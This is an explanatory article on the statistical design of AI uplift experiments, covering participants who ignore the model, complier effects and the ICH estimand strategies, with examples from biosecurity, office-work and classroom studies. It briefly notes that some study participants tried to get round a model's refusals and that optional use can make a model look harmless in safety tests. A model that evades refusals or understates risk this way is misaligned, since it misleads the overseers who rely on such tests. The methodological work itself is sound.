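# How AI uplift experiments handle participants who use the model little or not at all

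## Uplift experiments and participants who hardly use the model

An uplift experiment measures uplift, the change in people's performance that an AI model causes. Researchers give one group access to the model, withhold it from another group, set both groups the same task and compare the results. Uplift is relative to whatever the second group has to work with. Researchers have to state what that is, because a model adds less for someone who already has the internet than for someone who has nothing.

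The results of uplift experiments increasingly inform decisions about whether and how to release AI models. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run such experiments and discussed 16 studies with them. Six studies dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven tried in some way to measure how much a model could help an attacker. The median study had 110 participants.

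Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) ran an uplift experiment on office work in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They recruited adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina and asked each of them to answer an email from an imaginary boss about trouble in a business such as a cafeteria. Participants had to read a report containing a figure and a table, work out what was going wrong and propose a remedy. The online platform randomly assigned each person to an AI arm, where the page included a chat window with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, or to a comparison arm, where people did the same task without the assistant. The outcome was a score from 0 to 10, two thirds of it for content and one third for writing.

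Access to the assistant raised the average score by 1.242 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.834 among people with more. These are large effects. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, moves an average participant above about five in six of the others.

Random assignment lets the researchers credit the assistant with the gain. The platform placed each person in an arm by chance, so the two arms should contain, on average, equal shares of fluent writers, tired people and people who handle this sort of problem for a living. The same is true of traits the researchers didn't measure. Chance still leaves some differences, which tend to be larger in small studies, and dropouts can also upset the balance. In Argentina the platform assigned 1,795 people and 1,174 finished, but the completion rates were close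 (64% in the AI arm, 66% in the comparison arm), and Cruces and colleagues found no significant imbalance in the traits they had recorded.

Without random assignment, a researcher would have to compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for these experiments, warns that those who choose to use AI may be more motivated. They could then outperform the others even if AI did not help them.

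### Access, use and skill

Most uplift experiments randomise only access, meaning whether a participant can use the model. They leave it to the participants with access whether they use it, how much and how well. This arrangement is known as free use.

Cruces and colleagues encouraged people in the AI arm to use the assistant but told them that it was optional and that their pay depended only on their answers. In a short tutorial before the task, 94% interacted with the assistant, and 84% used it during the task, so at least one person in ten tried it and then did the task without it. In the chat logs, users with more education wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work with the assistant somewhat better.

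Participants' use of the model can vary more when tasks are longer and harder. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to AI models during eight weeks of laboratory work. The novices' use ranged from near zero to 1.4 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

Participants choose how much to use the model, and that choice reflects differences between them. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, illustrates the difficulty with an old example from economics, in which people choose between hunting and fishing. If each person picks the work at which they are more productive, the average catches of hunters and fishers reveal little about how much a hunter would catch by fishing. Similarly, people in the AI arm who use the model and people who ignore it may have differed in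 ability, confidence or patience before the experiment began. Randomization doesn't even out those differences, because it determines only which arm people are in and not whether they use the model.

### Four types of participant

Statisticians sort participants by what they would do under each assignment. Four people facing the email task can stand for the possibilities:

- Ana is a complier. With the chat window in front of her she asks the assistant for a draft. Without it she writes the reply herself.
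- Bruno is a never-user. He answers emails like this every day and ignores the chat window. His reply would be the same in either arm.
- Clara is an always-user. In the AI arm she uses the assistant, and in the comparison arm she quietly opens a chatbot on her phone, against the instructions.
- Mateo is a defier, who does the opposite of what his assignment suggests. Offered the assistant, he sets out to prove that he can manage alone. Refused it, he feels cheated and finds a chatbot elsewhere.

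A person's type depends on both what they would do with access and what they would do without it. The experiment puts each person in only one arm, so the researcher observes only one of these behaviours. Imbens points out that every observed behaviour therefore fits two types.

| Arm | What the researcher observes | Possible types |
|---|---|---|
| AI arm | Uses AI | Complier or always-user |
| AI arm | Does not use AI | Never-user or defier |
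| Comparison arm | Uses AI | Always-user or defier |
| Comparison arm | Does not use AI | Complier or never-user |

Researchers usually narrow this down by assuming that there are no defiers. Edwards, Thompson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical inference for a complier average causal effect in cluster randomised trials*, a paper on medical trials, that defiers would be unlikely to consent to take part. The assumption seems reasonable for most uplift experiments too, since few people would use a chatbot only if they were assigned to the group without one.

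Always-users are harder to rule out. An experiment has none if the comparison arm cannot get the treatment, which is often true of a new drug. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that a patient in a drug trial will probably not get the drug on their own, whereas someone with an internet connection can easily find a model. AI use in the comparison arm is known as contamination. In the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues suspected it in about 13% of that arm.

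With defiers ruled out, the researcher can estimate how common each type is. In Argentina, 16% of the AI arm didn't use the assistant, so they must be never-users, and about 13% of the comparison arm used AI, so they must be always-users. Random assignment gives both arms roughly the same mix of types, so the remaining 71% or so are compliers. The researcher still can't identify individual compliers, because someone like Ana would use AI in the AI arm, just like Clara, and go without it in the comparison arm, just like Bruno.

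These labels treat use as yes or no, so a participant who types one idle question may count as a user or a non-user depending on where the researcher draws the line. They also apply only to a particular experiment, since Bruno might well use the assistant if the task were unfamiliar or the chat window were easier to use.

### Why people leave the model alone

Much of the evidence on non-use comes from workplaces. Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees from February 2026. Among people who do not use the AI tools their employer provides, 46% said they preferred to keep working the way they do now. Habit was also one of the most common reasons given by infrequent users, at 36%. Among non-users, 43% had concerns about privacy, security or compliance, and 43% said they were ethically opposed to using AI (the groups overlap). Privacy probably matters less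 in an experiment, where the task is invented and the researcher supplies the account, but participants still bring their habits and ethical objections.

Bad answers also discourage people from using AI. About a quarter of the non-users in the Gallup survey had tried AI and found it unhelpful, according to UNB, a news agency. In a Fortune (2026) report, a lawyer who tested AI for legal research said it made things up, even with tools designed for lawyers.

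Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, directly tested the effect of errors. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Going from one failure to five cut the bid by about a fifth, a modest and sensible drop, since a tool that fails half the time is worth less. But a participant who gets a poor answer in the first ten minutes of an experiment has seen only one or two attempts, and may give up on a model that would have helped them later.

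Other people do not know what the model can do. In the Gallup survey, 39% of non-users did not believe that AI could help with their work, compared with 22% of infrequent users. According to UNB, roughly 20% of non-users felt they lacked the skills. Even people who have watched a model work find it hard to guess what it can do, because models fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably show little uplift because they wouldn't know how to use the tool, but might do well after six months of learning.

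People may also not use a model because a task seems easy enough without it. UNB quotes a contract administrator in Maryland who uses AI for simple tasks but avoids it for work she can already handle. Experiments on advice also suggest that people rely less on AI when they are confident in their own answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models changed the beliefs of 89% of participants who had started with low confidence in their answer, and of 44% in a separate experiment where participants had started with high confidence. Both figures come from the last rounds, among people who received no feedback on whether the advice was right. But people who are better at a task don't always use help less. In Argentina, the more educated participants scored higher without the assistant, yet 86% of them used it, compared with 81% of the less educated.

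Participants sometimes use the model heavily instead. In one of the same advice experiments, they relied on it 83% of the time from the first trial, and their reliance fell only after feedback exposed the model's failures. A researcher planning a study cannot safely assume either high or low use, and so has good reason to run a pilot.

Why a participant didn't use the model affects how much they missed. Bruno, who writes such emails daily, might have gained little from the assistant, while a novice who never realised that it could read the report for them might have gained a great deal. Their chat logs can't distinguish the two cases, because both are empty.

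### What non-use does to the result

The usual way to analyse a randomised experiment is to compare the arms as they were assigned. In an uplift experiment, the resulting intention-to-treat effect is the average result of everyone assigned to the AI arm minus the average result of everyone assigned to the comparison arm, whether or not they used the model. The name comes from medicine, where doctors intend to treat a patient who may never take the pills. *Non-adherence in randomised controlled trials* describes it as the effect of assigning the treatment, regardless of whether people adhere to it. The main figures from Argentina are intention-to-treat effects. They include the 16% of the AI arm who did not use the assistant, and they count the suspected chatbot users in the comparison arm as if they had worked unaided.

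Non-use pulls this effect towards zero when the model helps. Bruno writes the same reply in either arm, provided that a chat window he ignores neither distracts nor encourages him. People like him add nothing to the difference between the arms, but the researcher still includes them in the average. If half the participants are never-users and the rest are compliers, the intention-to-treat effect is half the average gain among the compliers. Contamination also shrinks the effect, because Clara gets help in both arms and so raises the comparison arm's average score. Cruces and colleagues therefore call their estimates conservative, relative to a world in which the comparison arm had no AI at all.

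The intention-to-treat effect is still a fair estimate of what happens when people like these, some of whom will ignore the model, receive access on these terms. But it does not measure what the model does for a person who uses it, because a small difference between the arms can come from a weak model that everybody used or from a strong one that hardly anybody used.

The researcher therefore has to choose between three approaches, preferably before recruiting anyone. The first is to leave use free, so that the result includes people's reluctance to use the model. The second is to fix use in the design, by requiring participants to consult the model, prompting them to, or limiting how much they may do so. The third is to leave participants alone and correct for non-use in the analysis. People describe both the second and the third as controlling use, but the second changes what participants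 do, while the third changes only the calculation and relies on a record of use produced after randomisation. *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* warns that putting such a record into the analysis inappropriately may jeopardise the fair comparison that randomisation was meant to provide.

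## Choosing which effect to measure: access, use or skilled use

If half the AI arm in an uplift experiment ignored the model, a manager deciding whether to buy it for a department can use the result without adjustment, because many of the staff may ignore it too. An employee who would use the model every day needs to know its effect on people who use it. A safety team worried about a criminal who has practised with the model for a year needs to know its effect on people with that much practice. These are three different effects, so the researcher has to choose which to measure before deciding whether to let participants use the model as much or as little as they like.

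### Three questions

The effect of access is the change in results when people, as they are now, receive the model. It equals the average result participants would get with access, on the study's terms, minus the average result they would get without it. Both averages include people who never use the model, so this is the intention-to-treat effect.

The effect of use is the model's average effect on the people who use it. This average covers only compliers such as Ana, who use the model if they have access and don't use it otherwise.

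The effect of skilled use is the average result if every participant used the model to a stated standard of skill, minus the average result if nobody used it. In the first case, people who would otherwise have ignored the model use it, and people who would otherwise have used it badly use it well. Researchers have to specify the standard because an hour of training, a month of practice and an expert sitting beside the participant would probably give different results.

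An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. It has 100 participants, a test scored out of 100 points and a comparison arm that never uses AI. The table gives the average number of points the model adds for each group.

| Participants | Free use | Everyone uses it, untrained | Everyone uses it, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people who use the model if they have access | 12 | 12 | 18 |
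| 25 experienced people who ignore it | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 25 novices who do not realise that it could help | 0 | 10 | 24 |
| All 100 | 6 | 9 | 16 |

The effect of access is 6 points, of use 12 and of skilled use 16. All three are correct for the same model and the same people. The middle column also shows that if everyone used the model without training, the average gain would be 9 points. This is less than the 12 among people who use it by choice, because the experienced people have little to gain. If the people who ignore the model stood to gain more from it than its users do, the average would be higher than 12. A researcher therefore cannot assume that non-users would gain as much as users.

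*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the access effect and the complier effect separately, because researchers use them to answer different questions. It also recommends that researchers define the effect they want to measure before collecting data. Drug regulators have worked out in some detail how to write such a definition.

### How drug regulators define an effect

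Drug trials have long faced the problem of non-use because patients stop taking their pills. The 1998 international guideline relied on the intention-to-treat principle. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on how to test medicines, revisited that principle in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). The addendum kept randomisation as the foundation but questioned whether the intention-to-treat effect is always the most relevant one for a decision. The FDA published the same text as nonbinding guidance, under the title *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

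The framework centers on the estimand, the exact effect a study aims to estimate. Researchers define it by specifying the treatment and its alternative, the population, the outcome for each person, and the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in averages. They also say how they will handle intercurrent events, which occur after treatment begins and change what an outcome means or prevent it from existing, as when a patient stops the drug, adds another medicine or dies. For the office-work experiment in Argentina, the estimand would be roughly the difference in average score, among adults aged 25 to 45, between having an optional assistant on the page and doing the same task without one, whether or not anyone in either arm used AI.

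In an uplift experiment, the main event of this kind is a participant with access not using the model. Whether this happens "after treatment begins" depends on what the treatment is. If the treatment is access, it begins when the chat window appears on Bruno's screen, and he ignores the window after that. If the treatment is a conversation with the model, Bruno never starts it. A researcher who writes only that a study tests "the effect of AI" has not yet chosen between these two treatments.

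ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. Bruno ignores the model but hands in his reply, so the researcher has a score for him and only needs to decide what it means. If he had left the study instead, his score would be missing. ICH also doesn't regard intercurrent events as flaws that a good trial would avoid, since patients stop taking drugs outside trials too.

Researchers can sort cases of little or no use by reason, extent or timing, and handle each kind differently. Suppose one participant skips the model because the task is easy and another because the chat window crashed. The researcher might accept the first person's score as it stands, since people also skip the model for easy tasks in ordinary life, and estimate what the second person would have scored if the window had worked. This requires recording why each person did not use the model.

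ICH wants researchers to define the estimand from the trial's purpose before choosing the design and method of analysis. Uplift researchers may be tempted to reverse this order by running a study in which participants use the model as they like, finding that many ignored it, and then redefining the study's target as the effect among users.

### Five ways to treat a participant who ignores the model

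ICH describes five strategies for handling intercurrent events. When the event is a participant not using the model, each strategy leads to measuring a different effect, and some suit an uplift experiment much better than others.

The treatment policy strategy uses every participant's score whether or not the event occurred. It treats non-use as part of the treatment, so the result measures the effect of access. Researchers also need to foresee very little. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025) reports a view that treatment policy differs from the other strategies because it can cover events that nobody named in advance. In an uplift study, these might include an outage on the third day or a participant phoning a friend.

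The composite strategy counts the event as part of the outcome. A drug trial, for example, might count a patient who stops because of side effects as a failure. Counting non-use of a model as a failure makes little sense, because a participant like Bruno can ignore the assistant and still write a good reply. It would also penalise the AI arm for ignoring a tool that the comparison arm doesn't have. The strategy does suit people who give up on the task itself. If a novice follows a wrong answer from the model, gets stuck and leaves, the researcher has no finished work to grade, but can reasonably count giving up as a failure in both arms.

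The while-on-treatment strategy counts results only up to the event. ICH's example is a drug taken to relieve symptoms in a terminally ill patient, which can succeed before the patient dies. A participant who never opens the model has no period of use to count. If someone uses it for two weeks of an eight-week study, the researcher needs a matching period for the comparison arm, where people have no model to stop using. People may also stop because they have learned enough or because they are failing, so the length of the period depends on how well they are doing. The strategy is better suited to narrower questions, such as how often participants make a dangerous mistake while using the model.

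The principal stratum strategy limits the population to people who would behave in a certain way. Compliers form such a stratum, so this strategy can measure the effect of use. ICH warns against confusing the stratum with the people who happened to show the behaviour. For example, the users in the AI arm may include always-users like Clara. Under certain assumptions, statisticians can estimate the average effect among compliers without identifying individual compliers. ICH also advises reporting the stratum's size, since a 12-point gain among half the participants is a very different finding from the same gain among one in twenty.

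Under the hypothetical strategy, researchers estimate what the results would have been if the event had not happened. The skilled-use question takes this form. ICH expects researchers to spell out the imagined situation and considers some situations more useful than others. For example, it may be important to know how patients would have fared if a back-up medicine had not been available. It is harder to justify asking how patients who stopped because of side effects would have fared if they had continued, unless researchers can explain why those patients would have continued.

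"If everyone had used the model" is vague in the same way. People might use it because the study requires them to, because a trainer has shown them how, or because everybody uses such tools five years from now. Someone who uses the model only because they have to may paste in the question, glance at the answer and carry on as before, while someone who knows what it can do may give it half the work. The researcher also has to say whether the model's safeguards are switched on, because some people stop using a model after it refuses to help.

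The hypothetical strategy is easier to apply to contamination, because researchers can readily imagine a comparison arm with the internet but no AI, and can partly create one with computers that block AI sites. ICH lets researchers combine strategies, so in one study they could count everyone in the AI arm whether or not they used the model, and still estimate what would have happened if Clara had not used her phone.

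ICH also warns against confusing the effect among patients who could continue a treatment with the effect that would follow if all patients could continue it. It is easy to make the same mistake with uplift figures. In the invented example, the two effects are 12 points and 9 points.

### The case for leaving use free

The effect of access depends partly on people's reluctance to use the model. When a company releases a model, some people distrust it, forget about it or give up after one bad answer. A study that prevents this will overstate what the release changes. ICH makes a similar argument about medicines. Patients' inability to tolerate a drug may itself be a sign that it does not work well for them, and a trial that prevents events that would occur in normal practice becomes a poorer guide to that practice.

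People may be reluctant to use a model in a study for reasons that would not apply elsewhere, such as an unfamiliar account, a slow chat window, an invented task or modest pay. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to reduce any friction the study itself creates. Paskov and colleagues describe a related problem. Participants know they have an AI model, and their expectations of it may change how they work. Researchers can treat this as a distortion to remove or as a normal part of using AI.

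Free use also suits an analysis that counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the model. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) supports this kind of analysis because it keeps the randomisation intact and because not everyone who is offered a tool adopts it. This is a good argument against deleting low users afterwards, but not against randomly assigning people to training or required use, which also compares groups formed by chance. If some of those people refuse to use the model, the researcher can still count everyone as assigned.

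Supporters of free use can also argue that its results predict what will happen when similar people get the model on similar terms. The prediction becomes less reliable as people and terms change. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that even the same participants would perform differently six months later, because they would be more familiar with AI. Those interviews took place in July and August 2025, so participants in a free-use experiment that summer had more than a year less experience with AI than they have now.

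### The case for controlling use

A person who is determined to cause harm and thinks a model can help will probably use it. McCaslin and colleagues note that threat models, the misuse scenarios that a safety test is meant to represent, often involve highly motivated and persistent people. A volunteer who ignores the model out of habit represents such people poorly.

Determination would also make people without AI search for longer, read more and try again after a failure. If researchers push only the AI arm to work harder, they will credit the model with some of what the extra effort achieved. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using pay to give participants the motivation that the threat model assumes, and researchers can do this in both arms. A determined person may also be bad at using AI, or avoid a commercial chatbot for fear of leaving a record. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers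 to find out. As Paskov and colleagues explain, they have to rely on students, professionals or other experts, whose motives and constraints differ.

Habits also change quickly. One expert in the same interviews complained that people often confuse two questions. Many studies measure, in the expert's words, "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now?" But in a safety context, people often want to know how well users would perform if a company launched the model and those users became much better at using AI over the next few years. The expert wanted studies to separate the two questions and explain how to interpret their results.

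Training the participants in the AI arm gives a better idea of a model's potential, but a training session cannot reproduce years of practice. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people may learn very different amounts from a model over days than over months, and that a company testing a model before release may not have months. What people can do without the model will also change. Results from a trained arm therefore do not forecast uplift in three years' time.

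Dilution gives researchers a further reason to control use. If a quarter of participants use the model and gain 20 points each, the difference between the arms is only 5 points. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each arm has 55 people, or 110 in all, the median size of the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed. With the usual statistical test, the study would almost certainly detect a difference of 20 points, but it would detect a difference of 5 points only about one time in four.

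A defender of free use can reply that 5 points is the correct answer to the access question, and that the remedy is a larger study. But detecting a difference a quarter of the size takes about sixteen times as many people, which few uplift studies can afford. Researchers can also estimate the effect among compliers from the same data, but that estimate is uncertain when compliers are few.

Dilution is more dangerous when the people running the study hope to find no effect. ICH discusses this problem in trials that aim to show that one drug is about as good as another. If patients stop their assigned drug or take something else, the two groups can look alike even when the drugs differ. A safety test intended to show that a model adds little risk has much the same problem. Participants who ignore the model make it easier for the developer to conclude that it is harmless, whereas patients who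 skip their pills in an ordinary drug trial make it harder for the company to show that the drug works. A developer that wants to claim its model adds little risk should not rely on free use alone.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute comes from people treating a measurement of one effect as if it measured another. An employer predicting next year's gains can let participants decide whether to use the model, while a safety team studying what the model could do can train everyone to use it. Both results can be correct. They would conflict if the employer cited a small access effect as proof that the model could not help a practised attacker, or if the safety team presented its trained participants as typical customers.

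Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts. People disagree about how often would-be attackers would ignore a model or give up on it, how fast ordinary users will improve, and whether a few hours of training can stand in for that improvement. Even a safety team would learn a good deal from studying free use if attackers behave much like untrained volunteers, but it would learn little if they behave more like trained participants. Better evidence about how attackers use AI would do more to settle this than further argument about statistics.

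The two sides may also differ over how many assumptions they will accept. Estimating the access effect requires few assumptions, while estimating the effect among users or the effect of skilled use requires more. When the most relevant effect is hard to estimate reliably, ICH suggests using the treatment policy effect, presenting the more relevant estimate beside it with its limitations, and reporting how often the intercurrent event occurred. According to *Is Intention to Treat Still the Gold Standard*, two agencies that assess medicines, Germany's IQWiG and England's NICE, appear to differ on how important intention-to-treat is and whether to accept hypothetical strategies. The evidence for this difference comes from cancer trials in which patients switched treatments.

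### Too little use and too much

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies in biology and chemistry. Many said that participants in the AI arm often make less use of the model than researchers expect. Participants may not know, for example, that they can upload a picture of their experiment and ask what went wrong. Some interviewees had also seen participants rely so much on the model that they forgot to use the internet. For tests of maximal capability, which measure how much a model could help at its best, most interviewees wanted participants who had received training or already knew such tools.

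Researchers who report that participants used a model too little may have expected too much of the model. To show underuse, they would need evidence that more use would have helped. Participants who already rely on the model too heavily could do worse if pushed to use it more. A researcher interested in maximal capability should therefore try to improve how people use the model, and should not treat the number of messages as a measure of skill.

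A lesson on using AI for biology may also teach participants some biology. If only the AI arm receives it, the difference between the arms will partly reflect the lesson. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training both arms could avoid many such problems. The study then measures what the model adds for people who have had the same training.

The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described similar methods. Some suggested introductory training, and others suggested recruiting people by their skill with AI or balancing experience across the two arms. They also thought the analysis could be adjusted when people do not follow their assignment, but that this should complement good design rather than replace it.

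Neither set of interviews shows how common underuse is or how much it lowers uplift. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed 16, of whom 14 worked at American institutions and only one at an AI company. The interviews are still useful for planning a study because they describe practical problems that published results often leave out.

### Describing how people use the model

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) question whether uplift studies should aim for a single number. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, they gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common but complex biology task that took about three days. Five people had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an older OpenAI model, and five had only the internet. Three people in the AI arm completed the task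 on their first attempt, compared with one in the internet-only arm. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

With so few people, chance could easily explain the difference. If the model had no effect and the same four people would have succeeded the first time anyway, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the AI arm about a quarter of the time. Staff also offered help to participants who got stuck, for instance with writing another prompt, so the result doesn't cleanly measure what access does for people working without help.

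Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record successes and mistakes at each stage of the task, and give observations of how people use the model as much weight as the numerical results.

Their own observations show why this is useful, since an average score would not reveal the problems participants had with the models. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech as well as text, but they found it distracting and mostly relied on the text instructions. It also often told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. ChatGPT o1 seemed to avoid that problem, but participants said its answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed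 the work down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest basing the size of a study on the attacker's persistence. Their rule of thumb is to divide one by the probability that the attacker would give up on the model after a failed attempt, so a 1% probability calls for at least 100 people in the AI arm. They reason that researchers would want to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but the probability of giving up is not the same as the probability of success. Even if 1% of people did succeed, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Still, researchers who use the rule have to state how persistent their imagined attacker is, which they also need to know to measure the effect of skilled use.

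The case against a single number is less convincing. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" choice that requires one clear answer. But a company eventually has to release a model or hold it back, and uplift results can influence that decision. Watching people use a model also cannot show whether they would have done as well without it. At Los Alamos, most of the comparison arm completed the task by the second attempt.

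Describing why participants stop using the model is especially helpful for deciding what "skilled use" should mean in a study. If people stop because the model's answers are too long, researchers can teach them to ask for shorter ones and see whether their results improve. If people stop because they can already do the task, more training in AI will probably add little.

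## Arranging free, encouraged or required use

Once researchers have chosen which effect to measure, they have to decide what participants with access will see and be required to do. People may use a model far less when the chat window is optional than when the answer box stays locked until they send a message. The table lists seven arrangements, roughly from least to most control.

| Arrangement | What happens in the AI arm | What the difference from the comparison arm measures |
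|---|---|---|
| Bare access | People receive an account and may ignore it | Access |
| Reminders | Messages tell people that the model is there | Access plus reminders |
| Training | People learn to use the model, then choose | Access among trained people, if both arms train |
| Answer shown by default | The page displays the model's answer to everyone | Seeing that answer |
| Set procedure | People follow prescribed steps with the model | Access plus that procedure |
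| Minimum use | People must send a number of messages or spend a set time | Access plus the requirement |
| Recruiting AI users | Only people who already use AI take part, in both arms | Access among such people |

Recruiting comes last because it controls who takes part, and researchers can combine it with any of the other arrangements.

### Bare access

Giving participants access to a model without encouraging them to use it closely resembles a company's release of a model, but use is likely to be low and uneven. If the AI arm also works on a better-designed page than the comparison arm, part of the difference in their results will come from the page. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends the same layout for both arms, with the AI features switched off in the comparison arm.

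An early biosecurity study left model use optional but trained all participants. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Those with GPT-4 were told to use whichever sources they found most helpful. The training covered how to question a language model and where such models tend to fail. Participants had up to five hours for five research tasks about biological threats.

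Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and with 25 people in each arm of each group, the study could detect only very large effects. Some people in the AI arm never used the model, and others used only the model. OpenAI didn't adjust for this because it considered free choice the closest match to real use. It acknowledged that the results might understate the model's strength if people ignored GPT-4 when it would have helped, but added that attackers might make the same mistake.

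The company also wanted to draw out the full range of the model's capabilities, so it gave the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Optional use works against that aim. The study measured the effect of access among people with some training, so the small gains are weak evidence of the most that GPT-4 could have contributed. The experts and students are also hard to compare, because the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

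Researchers can check with little effort how much of a model's ability participants leave unused when use is optional, by giving the model the same test on its own. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They encouraged the AI arm to use several models but did not require it. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so novices would probably have scored higher on many questions by copying a model's answer. The check works only for tasks that a model can complete by itself, so it is of little help for laboratory work that somebody has to do by hand.

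### Reminders and encouragement designs

Reminders barely reduce a study's realism, since employers and software companies routinely send them. If everyone in the AI arm receives them, they are part of what the study tests. Researchers can also use an encouragement design, in which everyone may use the model but only a randomly chosen group gets reminders. This design suits places where nobody can withhold AI, such as a university.

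*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two such trials, run in 2025 in a compulsory econometrics course in Chile. Gallegos built an assistant on ChatGPT from ten semesters of course materials, and every student could reach it through the course website. Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third of the students received three messages that introduced the assistant, gave an example of how to revise with it and reminded them about it.

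The messages raised the share of students who used the assistant by 11 percentage points, from 51% to 62%. Midterm grades rose by 0.05 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The assistant may still have helped the students who used it. If it raised each user's grade by half a standard deviation, a large effect for a study aid, an 11-point increase in use would raise the average by only about 0.06 standard deviations. When encouragement changes few people's behaviour, researchers cannot use this design to distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

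Even with stronger encouragement, an experiment would measure the model's effect only on the people persuaded to use it, and only if the encouragement didn't help them in any other way. For example, a message that also got students to start revising earlier would raise their grades even if the model didn't help.

Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again and sent about half of them three emails on how to use the assistant. The advice was to treat it as a tutor, work through problems step by step, generate practice questions and check its answers. Use again rose by 11 points, but this time grades rose too, by 0.22 standard deviations, and the pass rate rose by 13 points, from 65%. Business students had separate marks for each part of the exam. Their gains came from questions that required written reasoning, and their multiple-choice marks did not detectably change.

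Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. The evidence that guidance helped is moderately strong, but the contrast with the earlier trial is weaker than it looks. The two estimates differ by about 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.15, so chance could explain the difference. The final exam also counted for more than the midterm, and advice to practise and check answers can help a student who never opens the assistant. Neither trial measured uplift over having no AI, because 95% of the students who did not get the guidance emails studied with some AI tool.

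### Training both arms before randomisation

A training session can teach participants more than three emails can. It should make their use more skilled, and perhaps more frequent, though they may still ignore the model. It also makes the study less like an ordinary release, where few users get training. The more participants use the model well, the closer the measured effect comes to the effect of skilled use.

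Training only the AI arm can also teach its participants some of the subject, because a lesson on using a model for biology usually needs examples from biology. An instructor might show how to ask the model why an experiment failed, and participants would see the likely reasons. They would also pick up vocabulary that makes ordinary web searches easier. Suppose the biology in the lesson raises anyone's test score by 3 points, and the model adds another 10 for people who have had the lesson. If only the AI arm takes the lesson, the difference between the arms will be 13 points, and all 13 will appear to come from the model. If both arms take it, both gain the 3 points and the difference is 10.

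McCaslin and colleagues add that training may change how participants think about the task or what they notice. For similar reasons, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against bundling AI with additional training. An instructor can reduce this effect by taking examples from another field, but participants may then learn less about what the model can do for their task.

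Training should also come before randomisation. People who know they will work without AI have little reason to pay attention to a lesson about it, and some may leave. Instructors who know the assignments may put more effort into the people who will use the model. If everyone trains first, anyone who drops out during the lesson does so before assignment and so cannot unbalance the arms. Hong and colleagues gave all 153 participants in their laboratory trial four hours of training before assigning them to an arm.

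This order also lets researchers test participants' AI skill after the lesson and before assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting such measures before randomisation, because knowing which arm they are in can affect participants' answers. For studies with fewer than 500 people, it recommends grouping participants by AI skill and subject knowledge, then randomising within each group. Otherwise, one arm could get most of the skilled users by chance.

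Training everyone teaches the comparison arm to use a tool it must then avoid, which makes contamination easier, and people in that arm who hoped to use AI may lose interest. Researchers also cannot learn from such a study how untrained people would do with the model or how much the training contributed. To find that out, they have to randomise the training.

### Showing an answer or requiring a message

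A researcher can expose nearly everyone to the model by displaying its answer on the page. Participants don't have to think of asking, but they may still disregard the answer. Using the model also takes much less skill, because the researcher wrote the question it answers. This arrangement suits short questions far better than weeks of laboratory work. A stricter version locks the participant's answer box until they have sent the model a message.

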